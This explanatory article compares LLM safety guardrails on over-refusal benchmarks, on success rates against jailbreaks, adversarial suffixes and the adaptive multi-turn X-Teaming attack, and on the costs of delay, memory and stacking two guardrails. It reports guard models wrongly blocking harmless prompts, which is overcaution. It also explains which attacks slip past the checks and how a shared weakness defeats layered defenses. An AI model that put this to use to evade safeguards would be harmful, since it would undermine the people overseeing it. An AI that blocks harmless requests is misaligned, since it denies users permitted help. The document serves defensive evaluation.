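Researchers call this problem over-refusal, and they measure it with harmless prompts that look harmful. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of a student who asks how not to "bomb" a test. XSTest, a handwritten benchmark, has 250 such prompts, along with 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The paper's guard model wrongly flagged 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. OR-Bench is a larger benchmark, with 80,000 prompts that all look harmful but are harmless.

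Guardrails are more likely to flag a harmless prompt when it contains several suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guardrails on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three words typical of prompt injection. IBM's Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's error rate rose from 0% to 3.5%. Each group seems to have only 113 prompts, so Granite's mistakes would have risen from 2 to 12 and Qwen3Guard's from 0 to 4.

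ShieldGemma made no mistakes on NotInject. But in *TRACE*, which tested 18 guard models on prompts, replies and the written reasoning of target models, it blocked safe content much more often than it missed unsafe content. A guard model's false positive rate therefore depends on the kind of text and the definition of harm, so a good result on one over-refusal test doesn't guarantee few false positives in a particular product.

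Real traffic gives a better estimate of how often guardrails block harmless messages. *PGuard* reports that versions of its guardrail blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text prompts from real users, and 2.3% to 2.8% of replies. Both versions of Qwen3Guard in the comparison blocked more of the prompts. In the opening example, a rate of 3.7% would mean about 37,000 wrongful blocks, and only one flag in 42 would be correct. On harmless traffic that included images, *PGuard*'s guardrail blocked at most 0.6% of prompts.

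Anthropic's 0.05% is far lower, but it comes from screening for only a few kinds of weapon.

Attackers can also cause false positives deliberately. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that subtly altered images can make a guard model block harmless requests.

### Thirteen versions of nine guardrails

For their survey of guardrails, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that measured protection, false alarms and the resources needed to run each guardrail. They tested nine guardrails, four of them in two versions, for a total of 13 versions. They did not test RigorLLM.

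Of the nine, only SelfDefend, GradSafe and GradientCuff have not come up before. SelfDefend uses a second language model to check the prompt while the target model works on its answer. One version is meant to find the harmful part of the prompt, and the other is meant to identify the user's intent. GradSafe and GradientCuff use the target model itself. GradSafe checks its gradients for patterns that indicate a harmful prompt, and GradientCuff measures how its tendency to refuse changes when the prompt is altered slightly.

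The nine attacks included jailbreaks written by people, adversarial suffixes, prompts revised by a language model, requests split into parts, and requests in Bengali. Two of the attacks took place over several turns of conversation. In one of these, X-Teaming, a language model kept adjusting its approach based on the target model's replies. GPT-4o graded the target model's answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

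The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B as the target model. It lists X-Teaming separately from the other eight attacks because it almost always succeeded and would dominate an average. Wang and colleagues publish most of their false positive rates only as scores relative to the best and worst guardrails. The last column converts these scores to percentages, assuming that the guardrail with the lowest rate, the perplexity filter, flagged no harmless prompts. If it flagged some, the other rates below the maximum would be slightly higher.

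| Guardrail | Success rate, eight attacks | Success rate, X-Teaming | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 91% | – |
| GuardReasoner, input | 4% | 92% | 10% |
| GuardReasoner, output | 4% | 95% | 2% |
| WildGuard, input | 4% | 96% | 12% |
| WildGuard, output | 6% | 95% | 2% |
| SelfDefend, intent | 5% | 94% | 9% |
| SelfDefend, direct | 6% | 97% | 22% |
| Prompt Guard | 7% | 91% | 2% |
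| GradientCuff | 9% | 64% | 10% |
| Llama Guard, output | 13% | 96% | 1% |
| GradSafe | 13% | 95% | 3% |
| Llama Guard, input | 14% | 91% | 5% |
| Perplexity filter | 15% | 96% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 24% | 85% | 11% |

Across the eight attacks, GuardReasoner and WildGuard stopped most of the attempts that would have succeeded against the target model alone. Llama Guard, the oldest guard model tested, stopped very few.

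Against X-Teaming, only GradientCuff made a substantial difference, and it still failed 64% of the time. The output versions of the three guard models did no better, even though they read the conversation as well as the reply. On the other multi-turn attack, which used a fixed set of 600 queries, these versions reduced the success rate from 23% to between 11% and 22%. Reading the whole conversation is apparently not enough if the attacker can keep adjusting the attack.

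Nearly all of the apparent increase in attack success with SmoothLLM comes from this second multi-turn attack, which succeeded 89% of the time with SmoothLLM and 23% without any guardrail. Across the other eight attacks, including X-Teaming, the success rate averaged 23% with SmoothLLM and 24% with no guardrail. SmoothLLM did well against adversarial suffixes, which its random character changes tend to break, but did little against other attacks.

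The versions of GuardReasoner and WildGuard that check only the prompt flagged 10% to 12% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. When the same models also checked the reply, they flagged about 2%, and the attack success rate barely rose. Wang and colleagues attribute this to context. A question that sounds dangerous may get a harmless answer, and a guardrail that sees the answer has more information to judge by. Unit 42 also found that output checks rarely flagged harmless content.

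OR-Bench is meant to provoke mistakes, so Wang and colleagues also used 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval. GradientCuff had the highest false positive rate on these, at 8.3%. That is very high for everyday requests, so its advantage against X-Teaming seems to come with a serious drawback for ordinary users.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) used the same two benchmarks and found lower rates. Llama Guard flagged 1.4% of the AlpacaEval instructions and 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, while GradSafe flagged 0.1% and 0.2%. The paper warns that GradSafe's rates are low because its rule is permissive, not because it better distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues' results support this, since GradSafe lowered the success rate of the eight attacks by only 2 points.

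### Was any guardrail good at everything?

Wang and colleagues combined five measures into one score: the share of attacks that got past the guardrail, added delay, memory use, the false positive rate and the attack success rate. They scaled each measure from 0 for the worst guardrail to 1 for the best, then averaged the five.

This ranking would not suit a company that buys a guardrail to stop attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard came first with 0.83, although 60% of the attacks got past it. It scored well because it was fast, needed almost no memory and rarely flagged harmless prompts. The perplexity filter stopped almost no attacks but scored 0.62, higher than the 0.51 for the input version of GuardReasoner, which had the lowest attack success rate.

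The score also favours output checks, because one of the five measures treats the two kinds of guardrail differently. For an input check, a prompt that gets through counts as a failure even if the target model then refuses. For the output checks, the share of attacks that got through equals the attack success rate in every test, presumably because only harmful replies counted.

Wang and colleagues conclude that no guardrail did very well on every measure. The output version of WildGuard probably came closest. The eight attacks succeeded against it 6% of the time and it raised few false alarms, but it needed a lot of memory and could run only after the target model had finished. SelfDefend's intent version was fast and stopped about as many attacks, but it flagged around 9% of the OR-Bench prompts.

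### Delay and memory

Guardrails delay responses for every user, including the vast majority whose prompts no guardrail would flag. When Wang and colleagues tested guardrails on NVIDIA's H800 chips, most added less than half a second. Prompt Guard, SelfDefend, the perplexity filter and the input version of Llama Guard added almost no delay. GradientCuff and GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, were among the slowest.

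RigorLLM takes 1.02 seconds per prompt, which would put it towards the slow end of the range, though Yuan and colleagues measured it on a different chip. At that speed, processing a million prompts one at a time would take that chip about 283 hours. In the opening example, 999,000 of those prompts would be harmless.

In the same tests, a guard model consistently added more delay as an output check than as an input check. As Artificial Analysis points out, an input check can run alongside the target model, so it may add no delay. But the target model then starts some answers that users never see. Running the check first avoids this wasted computing, but saves little when harmful prompts are rare. In the opening example, the guardrail blocks about 1% of prompts, so running it first saves at most about 1% of the target model's computing.

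GuardReasoner used the most memory in the tests. WildGuard needed roughly 60% as much and Llama Guard less than 30%, while Prompt Guard, GradientCuff and SmoothLLM needed almost none. Memory determines how many chips a company needs to run a guardrail, and it may decide which one a developer chooses for a phone or laptop.

### When does a second guardrail help?

If one guardrail misses 10% of harmful prompts, adding another seems an obvious remedy. The result depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. With miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, false positive rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, and unrelated errors, a system that blocks a prompt when either guardrail flags it has

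$$m = m_1 m_2, \qquad f = 1 - (1 - f_1)(1 - f_2) \approx f_1 + f_2$$

A system that blocks a prompt when either of two guardrails like the one in the opening example flags it would miss only 1% of harmful prompts, but would have nearly twice as many false positives as one guardrail alone. Requiring both to flag the prompt would reduce false positives but let more harmful prompts through.

| | Harmful prompts caught, out of 1,000 | Harmless prompts blocked, out of 999,000 |
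|---|---|---|
| One guardrail | 900 | 9,990 |
| Two, either can block | 990 | 19,880 |
| Two, both must agree | 810 | 100 |

The last row looks very attractive, and Anthropic's cascade uses a version of this rule, with a low first threshold to limit the misses.

But the errors of real guardrails are correlated. Many guard models come from the same few families of language models and learn from the same public datasets. Even guardrails with no shared training can miss the same prompts, because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose 80% of harmful prompts are blunt and 20% are indirect, and each of two guardrails catches 99% of the blunt ones and half of the indirect ones. Each misses 10.8% overall, and multiplying the rates gives 1.2% missed by both. But if their errors are unrelated within each type of prompt, both miss a quarter of the indirect ones, which is about 5% of all harmful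 prompts and about four times the 1.2% estimate. Karne's results suggest that this pattern is realistic, since all four guard models did worse on indirect requests than on blunt ones.

When two guardrails make some of the same errors, the second also adds fewer false alarms. If they were identical, the second wouldn't change what gets blocked, so the company would pay for two guardrails and get the results in the first row of the table.

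Wang and colleagues' data contain an example, because a guardrail and the target model's own refusals are already two stacked defenses. Without a guardrail, 78 of 1,000 jailbreaks written by people succeeded against Llama 3. Llama Guard's input check let 563 of the 1,000 through. If its misses were independent of the target model's, about 44 attacks would have succeeded against both. The actual number was 62, so the jailbreaks that worked on the target model were also more likely than the rest to get past Llama Guard. A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would have expected Llama Guard to prevent about 34 successful attacks, more than twice the 16 it did prevent.

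According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), older research found that combining classifiers helps only to the extent that their errors differ, yet researchers combine safeguards for language models without measuring that difference. Several statistics can measure it, such as the double-fault rate, which is the share of texts that both classifiers get wrong. These statistics are an imperfect guide, since classifiers with more varied errors do not always perform better together.

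A developer should therefore test two guardrails on the same prompts and count what each catches that the other misses. The best pair is probably two guardrails that use different information, such as one that reads the text and one that reads the target model's internal activity, as in Anthropic's final version. Two guard models trained on the same data to read the same prompt are a poorer choice.

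Guardrails that rarely fail on the same prompts in a fixed test set may do so more often when someone deliberately attacks the combination. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* notes that if two guardrails share a weakness, an attacker who targets it can defeat both with a single attack.
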